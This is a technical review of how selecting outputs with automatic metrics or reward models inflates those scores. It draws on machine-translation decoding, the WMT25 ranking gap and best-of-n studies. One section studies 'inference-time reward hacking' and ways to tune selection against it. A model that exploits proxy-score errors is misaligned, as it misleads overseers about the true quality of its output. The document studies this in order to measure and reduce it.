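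Their test of indirect interference found fairly mild effects. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or with one of three QE metrics. Each metric favoured the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics scored filtered data above random data. With data selected by CometKiwi, chrF rose from 24.4 to 26.6 for English to Chinese, so at least some of the gain carried over to a very different metric.

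Interference was stronger when the same metric was used to choose translations and to evaluate them. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and applied minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with COMET-22. For English to Chinese, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

#### A minority of translations causes the conflict

To isolate the effect of interference, the researchers needed an improvement made without using a metric, so they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter version and used greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF agreed on whether the change was an improvement for more than 70% of translations. When the improvement came from MBR decoding with COMET, the two metrics still agreed for about 63%. The average scores conflicted because COMET rose and chrF fell for roughly a third of translations.

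An average can hide a minority of much worse translations when most are unaffected or better. A limited budget for human ratings may therefore be best spent on translations where the target metric and a dissimilar metric disagree.

MBR decoding with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less. The two metrics' scores have a correlation of 0.75 across individual translations. For English to Chinese, the average COMET score fell slightly, from 87.2 to 87.1, while chrF fell by more than 4 points, so COMET was inflated only relative to chrF. For the other three language pairs, selecting translations with either BLEURT or COMET raised both scores.

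Comparing metrics with each other can't show which one is right, so Pombal and colleagues looked at human scores from the 2024 WMT competition. In that competition, a Tower system that used MBR decoding with COMET came first on every language pair in the automatic rankings but not in the human ones. The researchers found the same kind of distortion between COMET and the human scores.

#### Language models as judges

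The problem also occurs with language models trained as judges. Pombal and colleagues repeated the experiment on Chinese-to-English translation with two such models, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Higher values are better in every column.

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
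| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting with either judge raised that judge's score the most and the other judge's slightly, while chrF and COMET both fell. A developer who tuned a system with one judge and checked it with the other would have seen both scores improve. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of the small rise in the other judge's score came from errors the two judges share.

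### Correcting the score or the selection

Pombal and colleagues also developed MINTADJUST, a method that replaces the inflated score with an estimate of what it would have been without interference. For a system that used COMET to choose its translations, it has three steps:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score of each translation from its other scores.
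3. Score the COMET-tuned system with the other metrics, and use the regression model's prediction in place of the real COMET score.

If a translation has a COMET score of 90, but translations with similar scores on the other metrics normally have a COMET score of 86, MINTADJUST uses 86. This adjustment needs no human ratings. But selecting with COMET can inflate the other metrics too, and MINTADJUST cannot remove error that all the metrics share.

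They tested it on 11 language pairs from the 2024 competition, in comparisons between the Tower system and its rivals. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 if a metric ranks each pair of systems as people do, with the same statistical confidence.

| Metric | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
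| MetricX-XL | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all comparisons, the correction made practically no difference, though it helped a little against the strongest rivals, where the ranking matters most. XCOMET and MetricX did no better than the COMET score they would have replaced, so the standard remedy of switching to another neural metric would not have helped here.

Some other versions of MINTADJUST did better. Accuracy over all comparisons rose to 0.851 with only reference-based metrics as inputs, and training the regression on translations from many systems raised it to 0.866. These were the best of 18 combinations that Pombal and colleagues tried on the same test set, so part of the improvement may come from selection.

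Another approach is to change how MBR decoding selects a translation. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, treat the table of pairwise similarities as a noisy signal. They use singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, to break the table into simple patterns. They then keep the strongest one to three patterns and average the cleaned-up scores.

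With 256 candidates from English to German, MBR decoding with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. Keeping only the strongest pattern had a small effect, reducing the BLEURT gain by 1.0 point and the BLEU loss by 0.6. It didn't help when MBR decoding used BLEU instead.

The decomposition may also be unable to remove the more serious biases. If a metric overrates a fluent mistranslation in every comparison, that translation's whole row in the table is too high. A uniform shift in a row is one of the simplest patterns, so the decomposition will tend to keep it. The decomposition is better suited to removing odd scores in individual comparisons.

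### Why the human results conflict

Freitag and colleagues found a clear gain from MBR decoding with a single neural metric in 2021, while Kovacs and colleagues found none in 2024. In both studies, people marked and weighted errors under the MQM framework, so different ideas of what makes a good translation probably don't explain the conflict.

Kovacs and colleagues think the main reason is that models have improved. Gemini's greedy translations had few fluency errors and got better ratings than the human references in all six language pairs. If earlier gains came mostly from better fluency and style, there was less left to gain, and the harm from metric bias could cancel that gain. The 2021 data partly support this. MBR decoding with the newer BLEURT reduced major errors in terminology by 53 and in style by 20, but mistranslations by only 12 and omissions by 11. From German to English, where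 beam search already made few errors, there was no significant gain.

Room for improvement alone can't explain this, because the smaller model in the 2021 study had worse output to begin with and MBR decoding made it worse still. The method seems to need a model good enough to produce reliable candidates but not so good that greedy decoding leaves little to fix.

The choice of metric might matter too. The 2021 gain came from BLEURT, and Kovacs and colleagues did not have people rate translations that BLEURT had chosen. They argue from correlations with their human ratings that BLEURT would have done no better than the metrics they tested. But the original gain was in English to German, and for that pair BLEURT had a correlation of 0.134 when it used the other candidates as references, compared with 0.089 for MetricX and 0.111 for XCOMET-XXL. These correlations are all low. Ignoring ties,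 0.134 means putting about 57% of pairs in the right order. They also come from translations that metrics had already selected, which tends to weaken correlations. They don't rule out that BLEURT would have worked.

The type of text is a less likely explanation. The 2021 study, in which the method first succeeded, used news, while the later one also included reviews, social media posts and speech. But even on German news, MBR decoding with MetricX had 3.47 error points per segment in the later study, compared with 1.95 for greedy decoding.

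#### What one rater can establish

In the later study, a single rater scored all the translations of each source segment, so a strict rater could not penalise one system more than another. But raters also have preferences, for example about formality, and a second rater might have ranked the translations differently. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but could not afford more raters. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of this kind of human evaluation, warns that differences between raters can outweigh real differences in quality when systems are strong.

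This makes the harm more certain than the lack of a gain. Noise can easily hide a small improvement, so "no general gain" does not mean that the gain was zero. Noise is a less likely explanation for the four significantly worse results, because in 24 comparisons between a single-metric system and greedy decoding, we would expect fewer than one to come out significantly worse at the 5% level by chance.

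### Later evidence on reranking

Human raters have since found large gains from QE decoding, though against a weaker baseline. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used CometKiwi to pick the best of 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Four bilingual annotators each rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments per system, and gave the human references an average score of 73.5.

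| Model size (billions of parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The baseline is a single sample at temperature 1, which will often be worse than the greedy translation, so some of the gain may only make up for quality lost to random sampling. The gains are smaller for the larger models, which is consistent with selection helping less when a model is already good. Still, the two smallest models gain 16 to 23 points, which is too much to dismiss.

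BLEU and chrF++ scores again did not match human judgments. They peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, and the small models never outscored the larger ones. But the annotators preferred the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates to the 32-billion-parameter model with one. A drop in word overlap therefore does not prove that selection has made a translation worse.

For English to Icelandic, however, the drop in overlap pointed to a real problem. All but the largest model often mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for these models while every neural metric kept rising, including several not used in the selection. Even these held-out metrics did not detect a fault that any Icelandic reader would notice at once.

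*Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) also reports that selected translations were better than greedy ones on all the features checked that depend on earlier sentences, such as pronouns and formality. Annotators checked only 25 examples per language. The examples were chosen to contain such features, so the result may not extend to translation in general.

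The 2026 work on reranking has so far relied on automatic metrics, mostly to find out how many candidates are worth generating. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) found that about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, out of a maximum of 1,024. In their MBR experiments, COMET-22 both chose the translations and measured the gain, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They predicted which sentences would benefit much more accurately for MBR decoding than for QE decoding, which used different metrics for choosing and measuring, so part of what they predicted may be metric bias.

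Chen and colleagues tested a method that stops generating candidates once the best score levels off. With QE decoding on the 2024 competition data, stopping early was about nine times faster than generating all 512 candidates for Hy-MT2, a translation model. The QE score, which was the target metric, fell from 0.837 to 0.829, but two held-out metrics improved. chrF++ rose from 47.7 to 48.8, and a language model judge's error score fell from 2.37 to 2.03. Stopping early also improved the judge's score for Hy-MT2 on the 2025 data, but for another model, TranslateGemma, it improved the score in one year and worsened it in the other.

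## The 2025 translation competition: automatic and human rankings

WMT's 2025 competition tested a fixed set of metrics on a much larger scale than these experiments. The organisers ranked the same systems twice, publishing an automatic ranking in August and a human one in November. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that 36 teams entered the general translation task. The organisers added 24 other systems, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and people rated translations for 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent, led the automatic ranking for 15 of those pairs but shared first place in the human ranking for only two.

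### How AutoRank combines five scores

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) describe the automatic method, AutoRank, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs it combines five scores:

- CometKiwi-XL, a quality estimation metric
- XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, trained metrics that also use a human reference
- GEMBA-ESA, a prompt that asks a language model to judge a translation without a reference, run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Cohere's Command A

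The five use different scales, so AutoRank converts each one:

scaled score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

Measuring the spread from the 25th percentile rather than from the worst system keeps one very bad system from compressing the other systems' scores into a narrow range. AutoRank then averages the scaled scores with equal weight and rescales the averages so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N. The result is a position on a scale, not a place in the ranking, so a system with an AutoRank of 4.4 may well be in third place.

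For English to Egyptian Arabic, the metrics gave conflicting results that their average did not show. The last column gives Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead over Gemini in scaled units, calculated from the published scores.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaled lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | +0.80 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | +0.72 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | −5.7 | −7.6 | +0.45 |
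| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | −0.15 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | −0.33 |
| Average | | | +0.30 |

Both judges ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT seventh out of 37 systems, but the three trained metrics outweighed them, and it finished with an AutoRank of 1.0, compared with 5.6 for Gemini. Human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100 and gave Gemini 60.6. They gave each of the four best systems on AutoRank less than 4 points.

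The organisers note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Quality estimation metrics usually have no information about which language the translation should be in, so they can't penalise this. The GEMBA-ESA prompt does name the target language, which may be why the judges came closer to the human result. Even so, the judges gave about 75 points to translations that human raters considered almost worthless.

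### Where the two rankings disagreed

For 14 of the 16 language pairs, raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For the other two, they used the MQM framework. The organisers gave each system a range of ranks because many differences between systems were too small to be statistically significant. The ranking also included human translations.

| English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT: AutoRank | Human score | Place | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AutoRank | Human score | Place |
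|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 2–4 | 4.0 | 83.8 | 6–11 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 80.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 83.4 | 1 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 77.6 | 2 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.7 | 19 | 1.0 | 94.9 | 1 |

Gemini was first or tied for first among the machine systems on 14 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT tied for first on Italian and Korean. Its median place among the machine systems by average human score was fourth, impressive for such a small model. It was also the best entry on 10 pairs in the constrained category, for open models of up to 20 billion parameters. For most pairs, then, Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system that AutoRank overrated.

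### Bhojpuri and Maasai

Nobody has established that the five metrics work for Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, or Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. For these two languages AutoRank used only chrF++, which counts shared characters and words. With one metric the scaling cancels out, and a system's position depends only on where it falls between the best and worst scores. For Bhojpuri, Gemini had the best of 35 scores (40.6), the worst was 2.3, and Shy-hunyuan-MT had 28.8:

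AutoRank = 1 + 34 × (40.6 − 28.8) / (40.6 − 2.3) = 11.5

That put it 21st. Tencent's system paper, *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the system's Bhojpuri chrF++ as 40.6. This is probably a copying error, because 40.6 is Gemini's score in the organisers' table. The paper also reports an AutoRank of 1.0 for every language pair, although its own table lists 11.5 for Bhojpuri.

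The drop seems to depend at least as much on the language as on the metric. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in Maasai, which was also scored with chrF++ alone, so its lead does not always disappear under a metric unlike its training signals.

chrF++ also failed to show how bad the Bhojpuri output was. Another system, IRB-MT, had almost the same chrF++ score (28.9), yet raters gave it 59.6 points and Shy-hunyuan-MT 1.7. One possible reason is that Shy-hunyuan-MT wrote Hindi, a related language with the same script, but the published results don't settle this. The Maasai ratings are hard to use at all. Even the human translation scored only 9.6, and the raters barely agreed with each other.

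### Which teams used the scoring metrics

Tencent trained Shy-hunyuan-MT with reinforcement learning on this reward:

reward = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek score

The system then generates five candidates by varying settings such as the temperature, and a second model, trained on the same reward, picks one or combines them. Kocmi and colleagues identify the last two parts of the reward as XCOMET-XXL (a larger version of the XCOMET-XL in AutoRank) and GEMBA run with DeepSeek-V3. The reward therefore includes metrics closely related to three of AutoRank's five scores. The organisers say only that this "may" explain the gap between the rankings.

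Zheng and colleagues say they used XCOMET because it correlates strongly with human judgments, and nothing in their paper suggests they tried to game the ranking. Most of XCOMET's influence came through training, so this case does not test decoding alone.

Many other entries used metrics too. Eleven teams reported MBR decoding, and nine reported using quality estimation separately. The teams' own summaries name some of the metrics:

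| System | Metric | Use |
|---|---|---|
| CommandA-WMT | MetricX-XL | MBR decoding with 20 candidates |
| Kaze-MT | CometKiwi-22, MetricX-24, ReMedy-24 | Choosing among 512 candidates |
| SalamandraTA | COMET, CometKiwi | MBR decoding and reranking |
| UvA-MT | CometKiwi-XXL | Choosing translations to train on |
| IRB-MT | MetricX-24-XL | Choosing the base model |
| GemTrans | Not named | Reward in reinforcement learning |
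| Algharb, Wenyiil | Not named | MBR decoding |

Algharb used a metric and still ranked higher with human raters than on AutoRank in two language pairs. For English to Chinese, it was fourth on AutoRank and first with the raters. For English to Ukrainian, it was sixth on AutoRank and in a three-way tie for first with the raters.

CommandA-WMT allows a more direct comparison because the organisers also tested Command A, the model it was built on. Raters scored both models on eight language pairs. Lower is better for AutoRank, and higher is better for the human score.

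| Pair | AutoRank: Command A | AutoRank: CommandA-WMT | Human: Command A | Human: CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
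| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved on all eight pairs. Human raters placed the tuned system clearly higher on the first three pairs and clearly lower on the last two, and the ranges of places overlapped on the other three. A developer who had only AutoRank would have seen an improvement for both Czech, where the human score rose by 6 points, and Egyptian Arabic, where it fell by more than half. Besides adding MBR decoding, Cohere trained CommandA-WMT on translation preferences and had it reason step by step, so the table can't isolate the effect of MetricX.

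### Other explanations for the gap

Weak language coverage probably explains part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's poor results. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), which describes a closely related Tencent model, does not include Bhojpuri, Maasai, Estonian, Icelandic or Serbian in its list of supported languages. Shy-hunyuan-MT was 8.5 points behind the best machine system for Estonian and 14.4 for Icelandic. For pairs with supported target languages, leaving out the Egyptian dialect and the two MQM pairs, the gap ranged from 0.2 points (English to Chinese) to 5.9 (English to Japanese). Serbian doesn't fit the pattern, since the gap there was only 2 points.

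Coverage can explain why the Icelandic translations were worse, but not why AutoRank put them first. It also can't explain the Japanese result, because the related model does support Japanese.

Some fall from the automatic to the human ranking was likely in any case, because regressional Goodhart applies to whole systems as well as to single texts. But lucky errors on individual language pairs would not produce 15 first places out of 16, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's advantage on the metrics must have been systematic.

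The two rankings also measured somewhat different things. AutoRank scored every passage separately. For most language pairs, human raters saw passages in context and rated only about half of the test set, chosen because the systems' translations differed most there.

The human scores also contain errors. On a shared set of passages, the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.69 for Icelandic but only 0.28 for Japanese, so the Icelandic result is stronger evidence. For Serbian, a translation researcher re-rated 40 documents and scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1 (85.8 to 82.8), while the official raters had scored GPT-4.1 higher on the same documents (93.8 to 86.4). Differences of a few points between strong systems are therefore uncertain, but the failures in Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic are far too large to be noise.

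### AutoRank as a gatekeeper

The organisers could not afford to have people rate every system, so they also used AutoRank to choose which ones people would rate. For each language pair, they took the eight constrained systems with the best AutoRank scores, then added the best remaining systems to reach about 18. For the systems not chosen, the automatic ranking stood as the official result.

Raters could therefore identify systems that AutoRank ranked too high, but not most of those it ranked too low. For Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT was 22nd of 37 on AutoRank and would not have been rated by people without the places reserved for constrained systems. Raters put it sixth among the machine systems, with 51.9 points. IRB-MT is built on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had almost the same AutoRank as IRB-MT, but nobody rated it, so it is unclear whether AutoRank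 ranked it too low as well.

The selection also makes it harder to estimate how reliable AutoRank is. Apart from the reserved places, humans evaluated only systems that had scored well, so there is little human evidence about the quality of low-scoring systems.

Another 15 language pairs had no human evaluation. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on AutoRank for all of them, and those results still stand. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* claims first place in 30 of 31 pairs, which is correct for AutoRank, but human rankings have since replaced 15 of those 30 results.

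### Human ratings for every system in 2026

In March 2026, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate all systems, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". The WMT (2026) rules allow exceptions for obviously broken systems and, if there are too many entries, for the worst unconstrained ones. WMT also decided not to release a preliminary automatic ranking. To rate every system within the budget, the organisers planned to choose which translations to rate during the evaluation.

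The organizers also changed the human rating protocol. Raters now evaluate several translations of the same text at once, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. This should make it easier to notice omissions and changed details, but it could also make a score depend more on which translations appear together.

The conference took place in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the released human evaluation covers 48 systems and contains 102,060 annotated items with 561,481 marked errors. Raters annotated about 19% of the combinations of passage and system more than once. In 2025, they annotated each passage twice for most language pairs, so WMT appears to have given up some repeat ratings to cover more systems.

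Teams can still choose their translations automatically, and some have moved from trained metrics to language model judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each text and then revise its translation seven times. A judge compared every pair of the eight versions in both orders, to cancel any preference for the one shown first. They selected the version with the best win-loss record.

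They tested this kind of judge on the 2025 human ratings by comparing how it and the raters ranked eight systems' translations of each text. The table shows Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. The first two rows are metrics that AutoRank used.

| Scorer | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.016 | 0.049 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 0.049 | 0.063 |
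| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.224 | 0.306 |

The two metrics were close to random. Gemini picked the translation with the best human score 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with 12.5% by chance. These figures probably understate how good all three scorers are, because the raters' own scores had correlations of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, and no scorer can closely match such inconsistent ratings. As in the study by Kovacs and colleagues, earlier selection with similar metrics may also have lowered the two metrics' correlations.

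LLM judges can also overrate translations that they helped select. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write half of the candidates and to judge all of them, so a ranking by Gemini could overrate their entry. Developers already use such judges for evaluation. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a Cohere translation model, reports GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings on the 2026 test set because XCOMET and MetricX "no longer correlate well with human evaluation".

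## Keeping the best of many answers: reward models and unit tests

The translation studies needed human raters to tell when selection stopped helping, but few researchers can afford to have people judge thousands of answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, which let them track quality up to n = 60,000. Code can also be evaluated cheaply, by running the program and checking its output. Reward models and tests both make mistakes, but selection exploits those mistakes in different ways.

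### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define what counted as a good answer. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. For each proxy, they generated n answers with a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, kept the one the proxy rated highest, and looked up its gold score.

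The proxy's own score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This formula fitted the gold scores well:

gain in gold score = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence that best-of-n causes, which is about log n − 1 for large n. The constants α and β are fitted for each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new results up to n = 60,000.

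The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the distance is twice and the KL four times what they are at the peak. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
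| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Here, 10 answers give 83% of the best possible gain, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is loses little by stopping early.

If quality and error were both normally distributed, the gain would be almost proportional to d and β would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret β mainly as a sign of extremal Goodhart, where the selected answers are unlike those in the proxy's training data.

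#### Larger proxies and more data

β gets smaller as proxies get larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. If β halves and α stays the same, the peak gain doubles and so does the distance at which it occurs. In the table, the peak would move from 148 answers to 24 million. With a good enough reward model, a developer may therefore never draw enough answers to see quality fall.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times did not change it.

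Compared with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

#### Limits of a synthetic gold standard

The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the model that labelled its training data, not from what people want. Human labellers sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and the setup leaves out this kind of error.

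The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, and the gold score would then miss some of the damage. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could prevent the results from transferring to real settings. Human-judged quality could peak earlier than the gold score does.

### Tuning how strongly to select

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how to stop near the peak. They define inference-time reward hacking as the point at which stronger selection still raises the proxy score but lowers true quality. They compare ordinary best-of-n with two alternatives:

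- Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the pick ignores the scores, and at a very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. DAEMON picks from its 25 candidates in much the same way.
- Best-of-Poisson draws the number of answers at random from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and keeps the answer with the highest score. This comes very close to the ideal exponential reweighting of all possible answers, with only one setting to tune.

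Their tuning method, HedgeTune, works for all three. For best-of-n, it has these steps:

1. Score a sample of answers with the proxy and with a trusted measure of quality.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1.
3. For a trial value of n, weight each trusted score by n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is how much more often best-of-n would pick an answer at that percentile.
4. Find the n at which the weighted average stops rising.

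Suppose an answer's quality equals its percentile, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The average quality under best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. A single answer averages 0.45, best-of-4 averages 0.62, and best-of-50 averages 0.07. HedgeTune would choose n = 4.

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar fault into a real set of 60,000 answers to one prompt. They treated the proxy score as correct except among the highest-scoring answers, where they made quality fall as the score rose. When the fault affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached around 50.

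A more realistic test used small proxies trained on labels from a larger reward model, and in some cases a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Tuning again kept quality at its peak. Where the proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which means no selection.

#### How many times quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, the average under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who saw quality start to fall could then safely stop trying larger values of n.

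The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Average quality under best-of-n is then 0.93 at n = 6, 0.05 at n = 460 and 0.63 at n = 10,000, so it changes direction twice as n grows. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if quality rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases, as it does in the experiment with the built-in fault.

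#### The need for trusted scores

HedgeTune needs trusted scores in addition to the proxy score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also shows that the proxy score isn't enough, with an example in which it keeps rising with n while accuracy peaks and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting trusted scores from a language model judge or a more expensive reward model, but a judge used this way becomes a target metric itself.

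### Limiting how much selection can amplify an error

Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as it was before. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this to bound the loss of quality from reward model errors. If the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers is ε², its mean squared error on selected answers is at most n · ε², so the possible loss grows with √(n · ε²).

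Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but scores 1. No other answer scores that high. The model's mean squared error is only 0.0001, but best-of-100 returns a worthless answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so about 63% of the time.

Drawing fewer answers reduces this risk but also the chance of finding a very good one. Huang and colleagues prove that, in some cases, best-of-n falls short of the best achievable result even with the ideal n.

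#### Pessimistic selection

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of answers from the strength of selection, which a setting β controls (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curve). It has three steps:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. Choose λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers in turn, accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

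Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.33, and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The method returns the highest-scoring answer about 58% of the time, the next about 33% and the third about 8%. Best-of-n with a large n would almost always return the highest-scoring one. Because the weights depend on β and not on n, drawing more answers doesn't make the selection stronger.

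Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH), and multiple-choice math and chemistry questions (MMLU). The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 answers per question.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimistic | MMLU: best-of-n | MMLU: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic |
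|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice of method. The pessimistic method was ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only one difference, on GSM8K with OASST, exceeded the reported margins of error. The pessimistic method also had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n. Tuning n would presumably have avoided some of the losses with OASST.

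They expected small differences here because their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. They suggest that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer might show larger differences between the methods. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studies cases where a model reaches the correct answer through faulty steps, which accuracy on final answers can't detect.

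#### A simpler remedy

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, or how often a selected answer beats an ordinary one. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is essentially optimal by this standard. The earlier result depended on rare answers that greatly affect average quality but barely change a win rate. Whether best-of-n looks optimal therefore depends on how one measures true quality. Win rate is the wrong measure if a rare bad answer could do serious harm, because it counts a disastrous answer the same as a slightly worse one.

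Best-of-n still fails on win rate when n is too large. One proposed fix is to choose at random from the top n/M answers, so with n = 10,000 and M = 100, the choice is among the top 100. No answer can become more than about 100 times as likely as it was before selection. In the example with the worthless answer, the chance of returning it falls from 63% to about 1%. Little is lost, because an answer from the top 1% still scores higher than an ordinary answer 99.5% of the time.

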